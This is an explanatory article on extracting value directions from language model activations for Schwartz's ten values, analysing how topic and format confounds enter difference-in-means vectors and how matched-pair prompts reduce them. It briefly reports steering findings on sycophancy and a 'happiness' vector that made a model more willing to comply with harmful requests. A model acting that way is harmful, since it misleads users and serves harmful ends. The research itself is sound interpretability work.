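# Separating a Value from Its Context When Extracting Value Directions from Language Model Activations

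## What a value direction is and how one is extracted

A value direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal numbers (activations) that researchers take to represent a human value, such as security or tradition. To extract one, they run texts that express the value and texts that do not through the model, then subtract the average activations on the second set from the average on the first. Many papers call the result a value vector. Researchers can measure how far a new text's activations lie along it to estimate how strongly the value is present. They can also add it to the activations while the model writes to push the output towards the value, which is called steering.

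The method takes little compute and doesn't change the model's weights. But the subtraction picks up every consistent difference between the two sets of texts, including differences unrelated to the value. A text's context is everything in it apart from the target value, including its topic, wording, grammar, format and any instructions. A context feature that appears more often in one set than in the other is a confound.

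### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. To do this, it passes every token through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer takes the list as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the list as a "residual stream". After any layer, the list is the sum of the token's starting values and the outputs of every layer so far. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the list into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

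The list runs to hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Layers pass information to each other only through this list, so it carries topic, grammar, tone and language together, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. If the model computes anything about the values in a passage, that information is mixed in with the rest. No single number has to stand for anything, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, rotate the model's matrices to match, and get identical behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are particular mixtures of all the numbers, and don't expect to find a single number that represents a value such as security.

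### The assumption that concepts are directions

Searching for a direction assumes that the model encodes the concept as one. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known early support came in 2013 from word vectors, the lists of numbers that older models assigned to single words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction represented gender wherever it appeared.

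In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that models encode all features as directions, from a weak version, that they encode some features this way. The strong version is false because language models encode some features in other ways, such as placing the days of the week around a circle. Many cases support the weak version, but it is so loose that hardly anything could refute it, and evidence for one feature in one model does not carry over to other features or models. Lee and colleagues also criticize much of the literature for assuming the hypothesis to justify using linear tools.

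Researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations of a model that had learned the board game Othello. The classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at distinguishing black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms of whose pieces they were rather than their color, which the researchers had tried first. A psychologist's definition of "security" could similarly fail to match the distinctions a model uses.

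Most work on value directions assumes the hypothesis, and *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) does so explicitly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) gives some reason for caution. It examined steering on 36 datasets of model behaviour and personality, where earlier work had found that the same vector could help on one input and have no effect, or the opposite effect, on another. Steering was more reliable where the individual positive-minus-negative differences pointed the same way. Braun's explanation is that a straight line approximates some behaviours well and others badly. There is no obvious reason why values would be different.

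### The basic recipe

The procedure has four steps.

1. **Collect texts.** The researcher gathers a positive set *P* that expresses the target value and a negative set *N* that lacks it or expresses its opposite. For tradition, a positive text might advise someone to keep up the family's holiday customs, and a negative text might advise dropping them.
2. **Record activations.** The researcher runs each text *x* through the model and saves the residual stream at a chosen layer. Since every token has its own activation, there is a further choice between taking one token, often the last, and averaging over all the tokens of a response. Call the saved list *a(x)*.
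3. **Subtract the averages.** This gives the difference-in-means vector:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} a(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} a(x)$$

4. **Read or steer.** To read the value in a new text, the researcher projects its activation onto the vector, which means multiplying the two lists number by number, adding up the products and dividing by the vector's length:

$$s(x) = \frac{a(x) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

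To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the activation *h* at the chosen layer as the model generates each token:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The multiplier α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the value.

As a hypothetical example, each activation has two numbers. If the positive texts average (5, 2) and the negative texts average (1, 2), the vector is (4, 0). A new text with activation (3, 7) has a projection of 3, and steering with α = 0.5 moves it to (5, 7). The second number doesn't affect the projection, and steering doesn't change it, because its average is the same in both sets. Researchers compare two vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

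Studies carry out these steps differently. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) starts from 26,334 questions people had asked chatbots, uses a second model to sort the responses by whether they expressed the value, and averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) instead pools all tokens from all responses, so a long response counts for more than a short one. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) builds its vectors from pairs of short pieces of advice, one that strongly expresses a value and one that does not, and adds together the vectors for the values a user holds.

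Han and colleagues argue that averaging over many varied prompts reduces the effect of features peculiar to any one prompt. This is true of features that occur equally on both sides of the comparison, but no amount of averaging removes a feature that consistently appears on only one side.

### Where the method came from

The immediate predecessor used a single pair of prompts. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted a model's activations on the word "Hate" from those on "Love" and added the difference back in while the model continued a sentence. The model then continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. Adding a similar vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, raised the share of wedding-related completions from about 2% to over 90%.

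A single pair gives a noisy vector. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced what became the standard method, CAA, which uses hundreds of pairs. Later papers tend to cite the conference version as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024). Each pair consists of the same two-option question followed by a different answer letter, one for the behaviour and one for its opposite. The researchers take the difference between the activations at the two letters, average it over all pairs, and add the result at every token after the user's prompt. Because the two texts in a pair differ only in the final letter, the question's own content should cancel in the subtraction.

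Panickssery and colleagues tested steering for seven behaviours at every layer of Meta's Llama 2 chat models. It worked best around layer 13 in the smaller model and layer 14 or 15 in the larger, and large multipliers made the writing worse. The effects varied by behaviour. In the larger model, raising the multiplier from −1 to +1 increased the average probability of the answer that accepts correction or change by humans from 0.45 to 0.83. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the probability rose only from 0.56 to 0.60, and it was 0.63 without steering.

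An older method gets the direction from a classifier. A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations to predict which set a text came from, and the weights serve as the direction. The idea goes back to the concept activation vector, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) developed for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They collected pictures of a concept, such as stripes, along with random pictures, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart from a layer's activations. The vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary represented stripes. They could then test whether moving the activations slightly along this vector raised the network's score for "zebra".

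Kim and colleagues already noted that any set of images yields such a vector, even a set chosen at random. They therefore retrained each vector against fresh random images, typically 500 times, and kept only concepts that gave consistent results. They also built a vector from pictures labelled "CEO" and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, apparently because the vector had picked up what chief executives wear in photographs.

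Jin and colleagues carried the probe over to values. Their classifier computes the probability that an activation *a* comes from a positive text as

$$p(a) = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot a + b)$$

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The value vector is *w* divided by its own length. A probe and a difference in means can point in somewhat different directions, since training adjusts the probe's weights to separate the two sets as well as possible. Both depend entirely on the texts that go in.

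The logit lens, a technique from 2020, is a quick way to inspect a direction. It applies the model's output matrix, which normally converts the final activation into token scores, to a value vector to show which tokens that vector would make more likely. Jin and colleagues did this near the top of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The tokens for their achievement vector included "perseverance" and "persistence", and those for their hedonism vector included "indulge" and "treats". The list for security includes "security", "diligence" and "awareness", but its first token is "Installing", which seems more related to software than to a human value, and several other lists contain fragments of code. The lens is also imprecise. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it failed to give plausible predictions on some models, including BLOOM and GPT Neo, and that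 middle layers may represent features differently from the final one.

### Schwartz's ten values

Most studies of value directions take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance from person to person and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. His theory distinguishes ten values by the motivation behind each.

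| Value | Central goal | Broader group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently; creating and exploring | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success through competence, by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
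| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and oneself | Conservation |
| Conformity | Holding back impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
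| Universalism | Understanding and protecting all people, and nature | Self-transcendence |

The values form a circle in this order, so the last, universalism, is next to the first, self-direction. Neighbouring values have similar motives, and values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. For example, seeking novelty tends to undermine custom, and seeking success for oneself can get in the way of helping others. Tradition and conformity share one wedge, with tradition on the outside. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 nations.

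The circle is useful for work on language models because it predicts which value vectors should resemble each other. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested that prediction on a refined list of 20 values and found a moderate match, with a rank correlation of up to 0.51 between the vectors' similarities and those the theory predicts. The circle also implies that some overlap is legitimate, so a security vector that partly resembles a conformity vector may still be accurate.

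The definition also shows why extraction is hard. According to Schwartz (2022), values differ from norms and attitudes in that they transcend particular actions and situations. But a text always describes a particular situation, so researchers have to extract something general from examples that are each about holidays, money, or a quarrel at work.

### When "security" means passwords and savings

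Jin and colleagues had this problem when they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for texts that did and did not express security. The positive texts were often about digital and financial matters, and the negative texts rarely were. Security in Schwartz's sense also includes the stability of societies and friendships, but a direction extracted from these texts may mostly represent online accounts and savings.

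Suppose an auditor measures how much weight a model gives to security, using a direction that instead tracks whether a text is about money. A reply that recommends a reckless investment could score high, while a reply that urges neighbours to keep the peace could score low. The auditor would be measuring the topic of conversation and reporting it as the model's values.

Steering with the same vector would change the topic along with the value, or instead of it. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector shows that a difference of activations can readily control what a model talks about, so a financial component in a security vector is unlikely to be harmless. Jin and colleagues found that vectors from their uncontrolled texts gave weaker control over the value. Hiramatsu and colleagues cite earlier work with broadly similar side effects, in which a "happiness" vector made a model more willing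 to comply with harmful requests and a feature for awareness of gender bias made age bias worse.

Features other than topic can also leak into a value direction. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) built vectors for workplace values by contrasting responses that followed all the values relevant to a scenario with responses that violated them. Their vectors for integrity, compliance and accountability had cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94. The three vectors had mostly captured the difference between obeying and disobeying, which the contrasts had in common, so steering with the integrity vector would have strengthened all three values. Such a vector can still improve behaviour on a test of integrity, so a successful steering test would not have revealed the fault.

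## How context enters the difference between two averages

A difference-in-means vector is a weighted sum of activations, so simple arithmetic gives the amount of each context feature in it.

### The bias formula

Suppose the target value shifts a text's activation by a vector *g*, and each context feature *j* (a digital topic, say, or a numbered list) shifts it by a vector *bⱼ*. Anything else that varies from text to text counts as noise. If a share *pⱼ* of the positive texts have feature *j*, their activations average

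$$\bar a_P = a_0 + g + \sum_j p_j\, b_j + \text{noise}$$

where *a₀* is whatever all the texts have in common. The average for the negative texts has no *g*, and has their own share *qⱼ* in place of *pⱼ*. Subtracting the second average from the first gives

$$v = g + \sum_j (p_j - q_j)\, b_j + \text{noise}$$

Subtracting one average from the other cancels the part they have in common and leaves the value's full shift. Each context feature also remains, in proportion to its effect on the activations times the difference in how often the two sets contain it. A feature therefore adds nothing if both sets contain it equally often, however large its effect, and adds little if its effect is tiny, even if only one set contains it. For features that come in degrees, such as length, the difference between the sets' averages replaces the difference in frequency.

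The sum can have many terms. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoLexSteer* that positive and negative prompts often differ in length, syntax, shared wording, answer format and task framing. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example of one such term in an image generator. When the prompts for "old" mostly described men and those for "young" described women, the age direction also changed people's gender.

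Statisticians use the same reasoning when they estimate a treatment's effect from groups that also differ in other ways. *Low-rank Covariate Balancing Estimators under Interference* (2025) shows that if no imbalance exceeds δ, the bias is at most δ times the summed strengths of the other influences. The same bound holds for a value vector, with the lengths of the *bⱼ* as the strengths. Researchers can count the imbalances from the texts alone, but they need the activations to measure the strengths.

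The formula assumes that the shifts add up, but a model might represent security differently in texts about passwords than in texts about neighbours. In that case, balancing the topics gives the value's average shift over the topics in the data, weighted by how common each one is. The vector excludes the topic's own shift but still depends on which topics the researcher chose.

### A worked example

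Let *u* and *w* be directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, *u* for security and *w* for digital topics (*w* no longer stands for a probe's weights). A text's activation is

$$a = 2yu + 5tw + \varepsilon$$

where *y* is 1 if the text expresses security and 0 if not, *t* is 1 if its topic is digital and 0 if not, and ε is random noise with variance 1 in every direction. The numbers are invented.

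Suppose 90% of the positive texts and 10% of the negative texts are about digital matters, an exaggerated version of what happened when GPT-4o wrote the security texts for Jin and colleagues. The value contributes 2*u* and the topic contributes 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4 times *w*:

$$v = 2u + 4w, \qquad \cos(v, u) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 4^2}} \approx 0.45$$

A text's projection on this vector depends mostly on its topic. Ignoring noise, the projection is 4.5 for a text about a digital topic unrelated to security, but 0.9 for a text that expresses security but is about a quarrel between neighbours.

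If the shares are 55% and 45%, the difference is 2*u* + 0.5*w* and its cosine with *u* is 0.97. If both shares are 50%, the cosine is 1, even though the topic still moves each activation 2.5 times as far as the value does.

Adding texts reduces the noise in *v*, which has variance 2/*n* in every direction when each set has *n* texts. This variance is small in any one direction but adds up over thousands of them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the noise has a typical length of 9 when *n* is 100 and 0.9 when *n* is 10,000. In the balanced sets, this increase in *n* raises the cosine between *v* and *u* from about 0.22 to 0.91, and still more texts would bring it close to 1. In the 90/10 sets, the cosine rises from 0.20 to 0.44 and cannot exceed 0.45, however many texts are added.

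A large confounded dataset therefore gives a precise estimate of the wrong direction. If a researcher split each set of 10,000 texts in half and extracted a vector from each half of the data, the two vectors would have a cosine of about 0.92, and both would mostly represent the topic. Consistency checks, such as Kim and colleagues' repeated training against new random images, detect noise but not this kind of error.

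Using more texts does reduce imbalances that arise by chance. If every text has an even chance of being digital, the share of digital texts will typically differ between the two sets by about 7 percentage points with 100 texts in each set, and by about 0.7 points with 10,000.

**Projecting out the topic.** A researcher who knows *w* can subtract the part of *v* that lies along it:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot w)\, w$$

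Here *v* · *w* is 4, so the result is 2*u* and the cosine is 1. (If *w* did not have length 1, the researcher would divide the subtracted part by the squared length of *w*.) *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula as a best-case reference in an experiment with a topic the researchers planted in the data.

The result is exact only because *u* and *w* are at right angles. If they had a cosine of 0.5, the same subtraction would remove part of the value along with the topic, leaving 2*u* − *w*, which has a cosine of 0.87 with *u*. The researcher also has to know that the topic is a confound and have a good estimate of its direction.

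### Linear discriminants and principal components

Another way to reduce the topic's share is to use the variation inside each set. A linear discriminant, a classic form of linear probe, multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the within-class covariance Σ, a matrix that records how much texts in the same set vary in each direction:

$$v_{\text{LDA}} = \Sigma^{-1} v$$

This shrinks the difference along directions in which texts with the same label vary widely. In the 90/10 case, the variance within each set is 1 along *u*, where the only variation is noise. Along *w* it is 1 + 25 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 3.25, because one text in ten differs from the rest of its set. Dividing 2 by 1 and 4 by 3.25 gives 2*u* + 1.23*w*, and the cosine with *u* rises from 0.45 to 0.85.

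The whole improvement comes from those exceptions. If every positive text is digital and no negative text is, the topic doesn't vary within either set, so the discriminant doesn't shrink the topic component. Both methods then return 2*u* + 5*w*, with a cosine of 0.37. No method that uses only these texts and labels can separate the value from the topic when they overlap perfectly.

Estimating Σ is also hard in practice. In 4,096 dimensions, Σ has more than 8 million distinct entries, and researchers seldom have more than a few thousand texts. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The plain difference in means steered better, which the paper attributes to the number of samples needed to estimate the covariance reliably.

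Some researchers use principal component analysis instead. As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the procedure, they compute a difference vector for each pair of texts and take the first principal component, the direction along which those differences vary most. This isn't necessarily safer than an average, because the dominant pattern across pairs may not be the value.

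Suppose the researcher pairs positive and negative texts at random from the balanced sets. Every difference contains 2*u* from the value. Half the pairs also differ in topic, which adds 5*w* or −5*w*. These topic differences cancel in an average, but not in principal component analysis, which uses their squares. The mean square is 12.5 along *w* and 4 along *u* (the noise adds the same amount to both), so the first component points along *w*. It captures only the topic, even though the difference in means is exactly right on the same data.

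The table gives each method's cosine with *u* as the amount of data grows without limit.

| Digital share of positive and negative texts | Difference in means | Linear discriminant | First principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

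The last column assumes that the researcher does not centre the differences. Standard principal component analysis centres them by subtracting their mean. In this example the mean contains the value's entire shift, so after centring, the first component would be the topic in every row except the last, where only noise would remain. The uncentred component is reliable if both texts in each pair share a topic, but the plain average is also reliable in that case.

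In experiments on real models, principal components have shown little advantage over the difference in means. Xenos and colleagues steered three models towards personality traits and basic emotions, and the difference in means beat a leading-component method in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 6.4 points out of 100. A variant that used several components of the positive texts' own activations beat the difference in means in four of the six. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which the difference in means steered better than principal components or probe weights.

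*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested a confounded case. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On the contradiction items, the models' successes almost perfectly coincided with the answer "contradiction", so the difference between the averages for successes and failures captured a preference for that label. A vector from the first principal component also captured this preference, and steering with it cut accuracy on the entailment items to 44.2%.

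### Predicting a label and showing how a concept is encoded

In the table, the linear discriminant is never worse than the difference in means, but this depends on *u* and *w* being at right angles. If they instead have a cosine of 0.5 and the sets are balanced, so that there is no confound, the difference in means is still exactly 2*u*, but the discriminant has a cosine of only 0.90 with *u*. The discriminant tilts away from the topic direction because a digital topic raises a text's projection onto *u* without the text expressing any more security, and a good classifier has to cancel that interference.

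Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explained this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). In their simplest example, one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second reading from the first, so the classifier gives both sensors equally large weights. Anyone who read the weights as a map of the signal would wrongly conclude that the second sensor detects it.

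Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter, since they show how to extract a signal from the data. A pattern shows how the signal appears in the data. In another of their examples, two conditions differ only in the first of two channels, so the true pattern is (1, 0), yet the best linear discriminant has weights (1, 2). The larger weight falls on the channel that carries no information about the condition, and it earns its place by raising the correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92. For a single signal, multiplying the filter by the covariance of the data recovers the pattern:

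$$\text{pattern} \propto \Sigma_a \times \text{filter}$$

where Σₐ is the covariance of all the data, with both sets pooled. In simulations with 64 channels, patterns recovered this way had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true one, and the filters themselves only 0.44 to 0.76.

The same distinction applies inside neural networks. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that concept activation vectors from linear classifiers pick up distracting signals and diverge from the concept's true direction, and proposed using patterns instead. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) argued that in language models, a logistic regression probe can miss the direction that represents truth when another feature's direction is not at right angles to it, even without a confound. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proved that the direction that represents a feature can be almost at right angles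 to the direction that best reads it, unless both vectors have lengths close to 1.

For a linear discriminant, Haufe and colleagues' correction recovers the difference in means. It removes what *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) calls suppressor variables, which carry no information about the label but help a classifier cancel noise, as the heartbeat sensor does. A confound carries information about the label, so the correction keeps it. For the discriminant from the 90/10 sets, the correction turns 2*u* + 1.23*w* back into a multiple of 2*u* + 4*w*, and the cosine with *u* falls from 0.85 to 0.45.

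The pattern accurately represents how the two sets differ, so it includes their difference in topic. Haufe and colleagues warn that none of these methods can separate signals that are correlated in the data, and that data analysis cannot show whether such a correlation is natural or a result of the experiment's design. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) model an activation as the sum of two concepts and noise. They show that the difference in means recovers a concept's direction if the concept varies independently of everything else in the texts used for extraction. They expect a balanced set of contrasting texts to meet this condition, even if the two concepts always coincide in the model's training data.

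Whether a filter or a pattern is better also depends on its use. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a graded series of directions between a linear discriminant and the difference in means, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best directions for detection were towards the discriminant end of the series. These directions scored a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference in means.

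In all six combinations of model and concept, the vector that steered best was closer to the difference in means than the vector that detected best. For truthfulness, the best detector shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as far as the difference in means did when both affected unrelated text equally. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. Neither concept is a human value in Schwartz's sense, but the results suggest that a vector that detects a value well may not steer well.

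### The worst-case argument for the difference in means

Nora Belrose, in a post for the research group EleutherAI, gives a theoretical reason to prefer the difference in means for steering. The argument still holds if the labels are noisy or stand for a slightly different concept from the model's. Belrose assumes only that the best linear predictor of the model's own concept, a weighted sum of the activations with unknown weights β, also predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess. The proofs require a convex loss function that never penalizes a higher score on a positive text or a lower one on a negative text. Nearly all losses for training classifiers meet this requirement.

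Under this assumption, β must have a positive dot product with *v*. Otherwise the positive texts would score no higher on average than the negative ones, and the sum could not beat a constant guess. A step along *v* therefore raises the model's reading of its concept for every β that satisfies the assumption. No other direction is guaranteed to do this, because for any other direction, some β that satisfies the assumption would make the reading fall. In this sense the difference in means is optimal in the worst case. EleutherAI later published a similar result for erasing a concept from activations.

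In the 90/10 example, even *u* fails this test. A model whose concept corresponded to *w* − *u* would satisfy the assumption, since (*w* − *u*) · (2*u* + 4*w*) = 2, but a step along *u* would lower its reading. The researcher knows that *u* is the right direction only because the example stipulates it, while Belrose's argument is for someone who has only the labels.

The weights β = *w* satisfy the assumption too, because the topic predicts these labels much better than a constant guess. The guarantee therefore applies to the topic as well as the value. A step of length 1 along *v* raises the reading of security by 0.45 and that of digital topics by 0.89. Belrose's theorem ensures that steering moves the intended concept in the right direction, but it does not limit how far other concepts move. When the direction is a difference in means, only the choice of texts can reduce the topic's share.

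## Writing matched pairs that differ only in the value

A context feature cancels out of a difference-in-means vector if both sets of texts contain it equally often. Researchers can't list and count every feature, but they can create each negative text by rewriting a positive one and changing only the value, so that the two texts form a matched pair. Jin and colleagues based their method, ConVA (Controlled Value Vector Activation), on such pairs, and later studies have reused both their procedure and their texts.

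### Prompts for unmatched and matched texts

Jin and colleagues first used two short prompts to ask GPT-4o for 100 sentences that promote and embody a value and 100 that express disagreement with it and resistance to it. Nothing connected the two lists, and for the value of security, they covered different subjects.

The controlled procedure starts by prompting GPT-4o to write the positive texts, which promote the value. The prompt template has four versions, for first-person sentences, third-person sentences, first-person questions and third-person questions. GPT-4o writes 25 texts for each version, which makes 100 positive texts per value. The template includes an instruction to cover a wide variety of themes and a suggestion to show the value through what characters do, say and decide. It also describes the value in words close to Schwartz's, such as safety, stability and harmony for security.

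GPT-4o then writes a negative counterpart for each positive text. Jin and colleagues instruct it to make the protagonist act in the opposite way, of their own accord, and to change the grammar and sentence structure as little as possible. They say the pronouns and scenario are kept fixed too, although the prompt they print doesn't include either requirement. They also tell GPT-4o to justify the protagonist's behaviour and not to imply that it is wrong. Without that instruction, the negative texts might describe careless or selfish people, and the direction would then include the difference between approval and blame.

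The examples below are illustrations, not texts from the dataset.

| Procedure | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | A strong password keeps your savings safe online. | Social policies should put individual freedom before security. |
| Controlled | Maria locked the door before bed because she wanted her family to sleep safely. | Maria left the door open before bed because she wanted her friends to come and go freely. |

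One of the straightforward texts gives practical advice and the other takes a political position, so they differ in topic and purpose as well as grammar. The controlled texts have the same person, place, time and sentence structure. They still differ in more than security, because the negative text appeals to freedom and mentions friends instead of family.

### Why rewriting removes features nobody listed

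Let $t_{ij}^+$ be 1 if the positive text of pair *i* has context feature *j* and 0 if not, and let $t_{ij}^-$ be the same for the negative text. In the notation of the bias formula, the two activations differ by

$$a_i^+ - a_i^- = g + \sum_j (t_{ij}^+ - t_{ij}^-)\, b_j + \text{noise}$$

If the rewrite keeps a feature, that feature contributes nothing to the difference between the two texts' activations, whether or not the researcher thought of it. The difference-in-means vector is the average of these differences over all pairs, so it excludes any feature that stays the same in every rewrite.

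Matching also reduces noise. Names, settings and phrasing make activations differ from text to text, but the two halves of a pair share many of these features. If the shared features account for a fraction ρ of the random variance, the vector's noise variance in each direction falls from 2/*n* to 2(1 − ρ)/*n*. With ρ = 0.9, 100 pairs give as precise a vector as two unmatched sets of 1,000 texts each. In the earlier example with balanced topics and 4,096 dimensions, matching at this ρ would raise the cosine between the vector and the true security direction from about 0.22 to 0.57.

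Once the texts are written, the way they are paired doesn't affect the extracted direction. Shuffling the negative texts would leave both averages unchanged, and training a linear probe doesn't use the pairing either. Matching helps only by making the two sets similar overall, apart from the value, so a researcher can check the matching by comparing the sets.

### Checking the words and the labels

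Jin and colleagues made such a comparison for security. They listed the 25 most frequent words in the positive texts and the 25 most frequent in the negative texts, leaving out stop words such as "the".

| Frequent words | Straightforward prompts | Controlled prompts |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 3: public, personal, security | 17, including family, financial, policies |
| Only on the positive list | 22, including online, digital, financial | 8, including safe, secure, peace |
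| Only on the negative list | 22, including social, individual, policies | 8, including freely, unpredictability |

"Financial" had been frequent only in the positive texts and "policies" only in the negative ones. With the controlled prompts, both words were frequent in both sets, and the words given as examples of those still found in only one set relate to safety or its opposite. This is good evidence that the rewriting removed most of the difference in topic.

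However, the audit covers only one of the ten values. A word could also make both lists but occur 30 times in one set and 10 times in the other, and so still add to the vector. Stop-word lists usually include "not" and "no", so the audit could easily have missed a difference in negation. It also would not detect differences in mood or sentence length.

Jin and colleagues also had three people check 10 random pairs for each value, 200 texts in all. The three judged that 98%, 99% and 95% of the texts fitted the value or its opposite as intended. This confirms the labels, but it doesn't show whether the two texts in a pair were alike in everything else.

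### From the pairs to a direction

At each layer, ConVA trains the linear probe introduced earlier, with *w* and *b* again standing for its weights and constant. Training minimizes the average of the standard logistic loss

$$L = -y \log p(a) - (1-y)\log\bigl(1-p(a)\bigr)$$

where *p(a)* is the probe's probability that a text is positive, and *y* is 1 for positive texts and 0 for negative ones. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second term. This must be a slip, because minimizing that version would favour a probe that labels every text positive.)

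The probe learns from only 200 texts per value, while each activation in Llama-2-7b-chat, the main model in the study, has 4,096 numbers. With so many more dimensions than texts, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training texts perfectly, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on new texts is more informative, and Jin and colleagues steered only at layers where it exceeded 0.9. But if the new texts come from the same prompts, they have the same confounds, and a probe that relies on a confound will still score well on them.

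Jin and colleagues also tried using 80% of the data with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Steering towards hedonism and stimulation worked as well as before, but for achievement and power the success rate fell by about 13% to 40%. They conclude that 100 pairs were enough for every value they tested, but such a large loss from removing 20 pairs suggests that the achievement and power vectors had not stabilized and that more pairs might have improved them. For comparison, Braun used 250 training samples per vector by default.

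Jin and colleagues decoded words, including the odd "Installing" for security, from their vectors at layer 31 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model has 32 layers and ConVA does not steer the last five, so these words come from vectors that the method doesn't use.

In *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained new probes on the same pairs. Their words for security included "crime", "safeguard", "Secure" and, again, "Installing", which may come from texts in which people install locks or alarms. A character who acts against security would not install them, so a rewrite has to drop the action along with the value. Their words for hedonism included "Spa", "theater" and "relaxation", and a character who gives up the pleasure probably has to leave the spa as well.

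### Steering strength and the gate

ConVA adds the vector at every token and at every layer that passed the accuracy test, apart from the last five, where steering made the output less fluent. It has no fixed multiplier. At each point it computes the smallest push that raises the probe's probability to a chosen threshold *P₀*:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{sigmoid}^{-1}(P_0) - w \cdot a - b}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

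For security on Llama-2-7b-chat, the threshold *P₀* is 0.975, and the inverse sigmoid of 0.975 is 3.66. If *w* · *a* + *b* is −1 at some token and *w* has length 2, the push is (3.66 − (−1))/2 = 2.33. If the probability is already above the threshold, the push is zero.

With this rule, a confound distorts the strength of steering as well as its direction. If the security probe partly detects digital topics, a sentence about passwords could exceed the threshold before steering, whatever value it expressed, and ConVA would not steer it.

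The gate is a separate classifier trained to detect human values in text. It scores the user's prompt, and ConVA steers only if the score exceeds a cutoff. The cutoffs for Llama-2-7b-chat range from 0.007 for hedonism to 0.6 for achievement. Jin and colleagues tested the gate on four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models: jurisprudence, global facts, astronomy and business ethics. The model scored 0.476 without steering, 0.272 with ungated steering and 0.455 with the gate.

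Random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score 0.25, so ungated steering removed nearly all of the model's ability to answer. The gate restores most of that ability by switching steering off for questions unrelated to values. The gate doesn't change the vector, so the recovery isn't evidence that the vector is free of unrelated content.

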